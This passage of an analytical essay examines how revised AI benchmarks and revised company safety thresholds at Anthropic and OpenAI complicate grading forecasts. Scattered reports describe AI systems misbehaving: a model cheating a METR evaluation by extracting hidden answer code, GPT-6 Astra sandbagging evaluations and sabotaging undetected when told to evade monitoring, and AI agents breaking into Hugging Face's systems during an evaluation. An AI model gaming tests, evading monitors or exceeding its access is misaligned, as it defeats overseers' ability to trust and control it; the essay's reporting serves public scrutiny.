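A bet can also pay out for a reason unrelated to the view it was meant to test. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), defines a crash by the revenues of three AI companies. Remmelt gave a crash about a 25% chance and Marcus about 4%, so a large enough fall in revenues would favor Remmelt's view by a likelihood ratio of about 6. That makes this bet more informative than the Olympiad one. But most of Marcus's 4% came from the possibility that one company would collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, in which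 case he would lose the bet without having been wrong about the market.

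## Benchmarks replaced while a forecast is running

Developers often repair or replace a benchmark before a forecast about it falls due. Someone who predicts in 2026 that AI will score 90% on a benchmark by 2028 may get no clear result if the developers switch to a harder version in 2027. Kapor and Kurzweil could write one test to last 27 years because nobody has to maintain it in the meantime.

### Why developers revise benchmarks

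One reason to replace a benchmark is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, ten releases between June and November 2026 tie at 98.5% on the first version but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the second.

Developers also have to fix faulty questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five. A system that answers every question correctly would score 95% and fall short of a forecast of 97%. If the developers drop the five questions, the same system scores 100%.

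Leaked answers are another problem, because AI companies train models on much of the internet, which may include the test. Keeping the questions secret helps less than it used to. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a company can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. The foundation believes this kind of training affected the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it. Part of its evidence is a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests the model had trained on ARC data, but some of that data is public, so it doesn't show that Google tried to game the test.

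Replacing a saturated test with a harder one or removing leaked questions usually lowers scores, while correcting errors in the answer key usually raises them. A forecaster who names a benchmark but not its version can therefore be proved right or wrong by a change to the test.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the benchmark ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 and proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle is unique, so memorizing the answers to others should not help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

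Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a second version of the benchmark three months later and a third a year after that.

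| Version | Released | What its makers said it tests | Early AI score | Best listed score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Deeper reasoning in several steps, on the same kind of grids | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, setting goals and planning in games without instructions | 0.26% at launch | 100% |

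AI took five years to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI and less than six months on the third. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for AI at launch and 100% for humans. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions.

Astra got the higher score with OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard software, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so more spending on computing does not explain it.

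Chollet had already dealt with a dispute over these conditions, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 would have done better with different settings. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out software built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he conceded "a potential parity issue" between companies but thought it acceptable if everyone could see the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but its summary table lists only one per release, which for GPT-6 is the higher one. A forecast that AI would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 was right under only one of the two sets of conditions.

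Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 contest had to work within strict computing limits, and in 2025 nobody came near the 85% needed for the grand prize. For 2026, the contest's last year, the organizers kept 85% as the objective but promised the grand prize to the top score, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. This change made the forecast "somebody will win the grand prize in 2026" almost certain to come true, without changing the odds of an 85% score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%.

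### Whether the claims about AGI changed

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. This is close to Chollet's position in 2019, so the organization has not made its definition stricter each time AI passed a test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it also said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI in September was consistent with its earlier position.

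Their account of what AI lacks changed from the ability to infer new rules, to longer chains of reasoning, and then to exploration and goal-setting. They are now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. All three existing versions use tasks that members of the public can solve without training. A test of self-improving AI might well lack that feature, which would make it a poor measure of the gap between AI and ordinary people.

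The foundation calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", but it would be more accurate to call it a fixed target that each benchmark covers only in part. No finite set of games can show that a system could learn *any* human skill, so passing a test can never establish AGI, although failing one can count against it. Anyone who forecasts "no AGI" by this definition should therefore say what result would make them concede that they were wrong.

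The foundation made one prediction that failed. Before the launch, it expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The foundation reported its mistake alongside the result.

### METR's time horizon

METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid saturation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, and that models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 are hard to compare. They chose task length as their scale because it has no maximum.

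They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and each AI model tried each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% time horizon. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 75% of four-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks.

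Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend held, AI would reach a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They trusted the trend more than any one model's score, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would raise or lower all the scores together.

The scale has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it are limited in length. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. It released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 with more tasks and new testing software, but within weeks it called that version "nearly saturated". Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

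The estimated doubling time for AI's horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days on version 1.0 to 131 days on version 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, was measured at 4 hours 49 minutes on the old version and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. An extrapolation from that model reaches 167 hours in about March 2028 with the old figures and in about September 2027, six months sooner, with the new ones.

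METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this change easy to trace by keeping the results of both versions on one page, with a dated log of corrections. But the old series stops with models from November 2025, so nobody can directly grade a forecast about later models in the old units. Kokotajlo and colleagues used the revised measure to grade AI 2027.

Scores can also change within a version. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can have a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones METR had kept private.

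In the same analysis, METR's researcher counted as successes the tasks Opus 4.6 had failed that take people less than 15 minutes. This strictly better record lowered the model's headline score, its time horizon, from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That range is too wide to settle most forecasts about the model's horizon.

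Cheating by models also makes their scores more uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in METR's June evaluation depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer (METR, 2026).

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. On the main measure, the best models' time horizon was about a work week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

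At that rate the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2027, more than a year before the range in the original paper. Much of the difference is probably real acceleration, but some may come from changes in the tasks. Both news articles state that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. Four is close to the figure from version 1.1, so readers of the articles would wrongly conclude that the estimated pace had hardly changed since 2025.

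### Costa's audit

A forecast made in an old benchmark's units can sometimes be converted to a new benchmark's units if enough systems have been tested on both. Costa (2026) tried this for the two versions of METR's benchmark in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint with data up to 12 August. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data on 62 systems, but concluded that the data could not support such a forecast without strong extra assumptions.

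His linking equation is

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score) + error

where g is the scale on which he compares the scores. If b is 1, switching tests moves every system by the same amount on that scale, and growth rates stay the same. If b is more than 1, the new test spreads systems further apart, so progress looks faster.

Costa measured time horizons in doublings (logarithm to base 2). Across seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to b = 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A 16-fold rise on the old version, which is four doublings, therefore becomes 4 × 1.206, or about 4.8 doublings, on the new version, which is a 28-fold rise. The confidence interval for b gives a range from 17-fold to 47-fold.

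A forecast of a 20-fold rise would miss if scores rose 16-fold on the old version, but the equivalent rise on the new version would probably meet it. Someone who had predicted a level, such as 167 hours, would also need to know the value of *a*, which moves all the scores up or down together.

Costa's slope fits METR's figures fairly well. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found. The two results aren't independent, though, because both come from METR's measurements.

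The slope is based on only seven systems. Leaving out one at a time moves it between 1.126 and 1.275, and the bottom of the confidence interval is close to 1, which would mean almost no stretching. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's intervals are wide. Errors in the old scores usually make this kind of slope too shallow, but the two versions share tasks, so their errors may be related. The direction of the change is thus more believable than the figure of 28.

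Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73.2%, came from METR's version 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is equivalent to one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. The 52 results appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 systems, so they contain less information than 52 independent results would. Because so many results come from one source, a mistake by METR can affect most of the evidence at once, as its curve-fitting error did in March. Costa chose his sample for an analysis that needed METR's data, so METR's share of it is weak evidence of how much AI evaluation as a whole depends on METR.

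### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Costa's second comparison shows that the choice of scale alone can determine the answer. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions and answer options. Only six systems in his record had scores on both.

| Scale for comparing scores | Slope b |
|---|---|
| Logit (logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) | 0.976 |
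| Probit (a similar scale based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

The new test appears simply to shift scores on the first two scales, but to widen the differences between systems on the other two.

Suppose a system scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, and a later system scores 97% on MMLU. With plain percentages, the later system's predicted MMLU-Pro score is 60 + 17 × 1.312, or about 82%. Using the logit slope gives 92%, and using the logarithm of the percentage gives 88%. If a forecaster had said 90%, whether the translated forecast had come true would depend on the choice of scale.

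Logit and probit never predict a score above 100%, but Costa warns that this doesn't make either of them correct. With six systems, he would have had only about a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as small as the one he observed on the logit scale. The two tests also demand somewhat different skills, so a formula that works for today's models could fail for models trained differently.

### Moving the target

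People who expect fast progress have reason to complain about new benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often select tasks that current models fail, which biases the comparison with humans. AI therefore tends to score very low on a new version at first, and sceptics can quote that score while ignoring the previous version that AI has just passed. For example, the accurate launch score of 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to how soon AI would succeed.

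Benchmark developers can defend replacing a test when the best models tie on it, because it no longer shows which model is better or what the models still can't do. ARC-AGI-3 exposed a real weakness in March 2026, and AI companies' progress on it by September was also informative. Neither would have been visible if the ARC Prize Foundation had kept only ARC-AGI-1.

Replacing a benchmark is justified as a way to measure current systems, but it doesn't change the result of an earlier forecast. If someone predicted in 2023 that an AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024, o3 made that prediction correct, unless the forecast included a cost limit. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 doesn't change that. Similarly, if a sceptic predicted in April 2026 that no model would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 that year and one does, the prediction is wrong, even if a fourth version has been released by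 then.

Benchmark developers should give earlier forecasters a way to apply the original test. The simplest way is to keep running the old version on at least some new models while forecasts about it remain open. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a typical time horizon evaluation, but testing a few models a year would be enough for most forecasts. When the old version has faulty questions, developers can publish scores with and without them.

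An old version of a benchmark cannot grade every forecast. METR's Time Horizon 1.0, for example, has too few long tasks to show whether a model has reached a time horizon of 100 hours. The best available evidence is then a score translated from the new version, which developers should label as a translation and publish with its uncertainty range. If that range includes the forecaster's threshold, nobody can tell whether the forecast came true. To make translation possible, developers need to test systems ranging from weak to strong on both versions before they retire the old one.

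Forecasters can reduce the damage by naming the benchmark version, the testing software and the computing budget, as Costa recommends, and by giving a probability that the benchmark will no longer be usable when the forecast ends. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, about a dozen METR employees forecast the best time horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

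## Safety targets and danger thresholds that were revised

AI companies also use tests to decide when a model is too dangerous to train or release without extra protection. Their public statements about safety are either predictions or dated goals for what researchers will achieve, such as solving a problem by 2027, or commitments to act if a model crosses a threshold, such as by stopping its training. Changing the test affects predictions and goals differently from commitments.

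Anyone who kept a prediction's original wording can see that it failed if its date passes without the event. A safety commitment fails only if a model crosses the danger threshold and the company doesn't act, so the company can avoid failing by moving the threshold first. Suppose a company promises in 2025 to pause development if a model completes 10 of 20 hacking tasks. In 2026 it raises the threshold to 15, and a month later its new model completes 12. The company hasn't broken its commitment, although the 2025 policy would have required it to pause. Readers can judge a revised commitment by checking what the old wording would have required for the next few models.

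### OpenAI's four-year goal for alignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". That meant finding a way, by July 2027, to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led a new team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI said success was not guaranteed but gave no probability.

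A footnote in OpenAI's announcement defined success better than most forecasts in this field do. OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include producing evidence that convinces "the machine learning and safety community". People outside the company would therefore judge the result, but OpenAI didn't say how many of them it had to convince. Machine learning researchers might accept a solution that most safety researchers reject. OpenAI also described the goal in two ways, as solving "this problem" and, more narrowly, as solving the "core technical challenges". In 2027 it could claim to have met the narrower goal and leave the rest for later.

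The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the team's predicted date or set a new one.

In the announcement, OpenAI also committed to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. This meant a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, though readers could easily take it to mean a fifth of all its computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, the pledge would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge still applied after the team ended. The company published no accounts that would let outsiders check whether it kept its word. Leike wrote when he left that his team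 had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

With seven months to go, OpenAI's tests suggest that it will miss the goal. The 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to confirm that OpenAI's methods detect the worst problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes get away with sabotage. Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, still describes rigorous arguments that a model is safe to train as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI now wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028, eight months after the team had hoped to finish the job with a similar system.

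### Amodei's goal for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal calculations. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the same essay, he made a separate, slower forecast that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability being a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal and this forecast can both be sincere, since companies often aim for dates they expect to miss. If Anthropic misses 2027, critics would be wrong to count it as a failed forecast by Amodei, and Anthropic would be wrong to say that the goal had been 2030 to 2035.

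"Most model problems" is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can get around this by planting known problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some found interpretability tools useful in the search.

A test of this kind would also have to count false alarms. Suppose a model has 10 of the 100 problems that researchers check for. Their tools find 8 of the 10, which is "most", but also wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. More than half of the 17 alarms are then false, and a company that had to investigate each one might not call the tools reliable. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

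When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that stand for a concept, in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might have a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found 3% or less of them. A tool could detect most problems without mapping every concept, so that percentage doesn't measure how far away the goal was.

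Anthropic does not appear to have graded the goal since. Its July 2026 safety policy includes interpretability alongside adversarial testing in a planned alignment assessment, a more modest role for interpretability than detecting most problems by itself. On a strict reading, "by 2027" runs out in less than four weeks, though some people would allow until the end of 2027. Anthropic could still say which deadline it meant and publish a detection rate for planted flaws.

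### Anthropic's thresholds up to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model reached certain capabilities, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including better security against theft.

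In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. The ability became a "checkpoint" that only prompts more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

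This change probably didn't exempt any model that existed at the time. Anthropic was testing autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and the doubling time of 165 days implies that the best models 13 months earlier could manage a little under an hour. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. In the same revision, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

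Two later changes were made much closer to the release of a model they affected. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The promise would have required tests for ASL-4 by about 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", though the version of its policy that dropped the promise also added new thresholds above ASL-3.

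On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it was meant to stop. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons danger was many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards in general) was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

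That argument may well be right, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements and specified which attackers they covered. Anthropic called the 2025 change "a minor revision", and outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would have met the earlier standard.

### From tests to judgement

Anthropic also changed the evidence it uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first version of its policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Since October 2024, the policy has required an affirmative case, which is an argument from all the evidence that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

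Anthropic also disclosed where it had fallen short of the old rules. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first revising the policy, which could be read as a breach. It had skipped some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, though the delay did no harm. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. The longer interval also made the rule easier to follow.

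By early 2026, Anthropic was relying on judgement for one of its most important thresholds, AI R&D-4, which concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The people making these assessments work for the company that wants to release the model. As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold, so a mistaken verdict would have mattered less.

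A company can also use its judgement to reach the stricter verdict, as OpenAI did when it assessed Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both using flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI's threshold requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and the company decided that Astra had crossed it, although it could have argued that two systems were too few.

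### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after its verdict on Opus 4.6. It has since reworded the new threshold for automated AI research twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified that overall progress in AI capabilities must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic said on its update page that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the change log it referred to "some substantive changes".

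The July version makes clear that AI can account for most research progress without the model crossing the threshold. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its historical pace without AI, and that AI triples it. Progress then runs at 1.5 times the historical pace, and AI accounts for two-thirds of it, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold because overall progress hasn't doubled. Anthropic explains that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that if other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may simply continue. This is a sensible way to define that danger, but a company whose AI does most of its research faces others, such as sabotage that its staff fail to notice. The policy deals with sabotage separately. It also has another test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than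 five times the cost.

The threshold's exact wording matters because other duties depend on it. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. For other models, the policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain situations also apply only to models that have crossed the threshold.

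METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. That is just under the threshold of 2, which falls within the estimate's confidence interval. METR measured only clearly defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole, so someone at Anthropic has to decide how to interpret the estimate. The same speed would be far below OpenAI's top threshold, "Critical" self-improvement. One of OpenAI's tests for that level is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

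### The end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment

The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when a model becomes dangerous. The company had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

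Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would still be free to pause then and would strongly consider doing so.

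OpenAI had already made a milder change of this kind in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* said the company might "adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change.

Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress openly. In effect, it has turned some commitments into dated goals, which it can miss without breaking a promise. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. In April it reported meeting two goals, including one to launch several ambitious security research projects. Outsiders can easily understand that goal, but launching a project doesn't make a model more secure. Anthropic has since set more detailed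 goals for the projects.

### OpenAI's framework and the first Critical model

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, limiting the development and deployment of models according to their level of risk in several categories. The second version appeared on 15 April 2025, one day before OpenAI released its o3 model, and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

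OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Under the new criteria, OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other criteria, it can measure the danger and the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and quoted the old Critical threshold, a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. A model that powerful could surely cause severe harm, so OpenAI's better argument is that persuasion is hard to measure. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared as a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote in May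 2026 to comply with the law.

OpenAI also stopped tracking whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own, six months after Anthropic demoted the same ability. OpenAI said the danger was not yet well enough understood. The two decisions are not fully independent evidence that the early thresholds were poor, because OpenAI cites Anthropic's revised policy as a model for some of its procedures.

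The strongest commitment in the 2025 version is that, for Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

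OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and described a two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run still on hold. OpenAI had paused that training because of a security incident, not because of the threshold. During an evaluation, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest run on 28 August. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, judged the safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later.

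OpenAI probably kept to the letter of its commitment, though that depends on when the halt should have begun and what could end it. A strict reader could say that all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" does not mean the threshold was reached, and that it specified stricter safeguards at once. But OpenAI had never defined in its framework what a Critical standard would contain, so it could resume work as soon as it wrote one.

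To its credit, OpenAI left the threshold's wording essentially unchanged while it assessed Astra, but it is now revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching dangers that had been hypothetical when it was written. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which does these assessments. OpenAI says the team remains.

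### Weakening or correction

Critics suspect that companies loosen their rules when the rules begin to constrain them. The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone understood the dangers well. One way to weigh these explanations is to compare each change with what the old wording would have required.

| Change | Timing | What the old wording would probably have required |
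|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes self-copying a checkpoint, October 2024 | No model was close | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic drops the promise of tests for the next level, March 2025 | Two months before its first ASL-3 model | Tests for ASL-4 by about May 2025 |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | One day before o3 | A persuasion rating for o3 and later models |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before its first ASL-3 model | Security against skilled employees acting alone |
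| Anthropic ends its unilateral commitment, February 2026 | Two weeks after its verdict on Opus 4.6 | A delay, if a later model crossed a threshold before safeguards were ready |
| Anthropic rewords the AI research threshold, July 2026 | Four months before METR's estimate of 1.9 | Unclear, since the earlier wording was ambiguous |

The companies' explanation fits the exclusion of insiders badly, but it fits the first change well, because that change gave Anthropic no immediate relief. Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite differently. It said that acting on its thresholds unilaterally might make the world less safe, not that the thresholds were wrong. That could be true, but a company would also say it if the commitment had become too burdensome.

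*OpenAI preparedness framework*, an early forum post about the 2023 version, praises the idea of binding rules but expresses hope that OpenAI will lower the thresholds so that they apply sooner. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework mostly doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

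A single revision can improve some rules and weaken others, and readers can't tell which from the change log alone. A company could show the difference by assessing its next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the results agree, the revision didn't reduce safety for that model. If only the old wording would have required a delay, the company would have to publicly justify the difference before the release.

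## Expert panels and surveys scored on fixed questions

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote, revised and judged their own danger thresholds. The organizers of a forecasting survey can instead ask hundreds of people the same written questions and score everyone against the same outcomes, so no participant can change the test after a miss. The results also show whether groups such as AI researchers tend to expect progress too early or too late.

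Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized an early forecasting exercise from 2021 to 2023. His professional forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by June 2022. The best score by then was about 50%. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions in that set had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others were not yet due.

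### How LEAP and the AI 2025 survey work

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of LEAP, the project whose strict definition of AGI led to a median date of 2050. LEAP's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. They answer a new survey each month, and members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government.

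For numerical questions, each panelist gives a median, a low figure and a high figure. They think there is a 25% chance that the outcome will fall below the low figure and a 25% chance that it will exceed the high one. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to separate each panelist's own uncertainty from disagreement between panelists, and found that the two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation.

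The AI 2025 survey was smaller in scope. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter, and asked them around the end of 2024 to forecast values for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Their results are weak evidence about AI experts in general.

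| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
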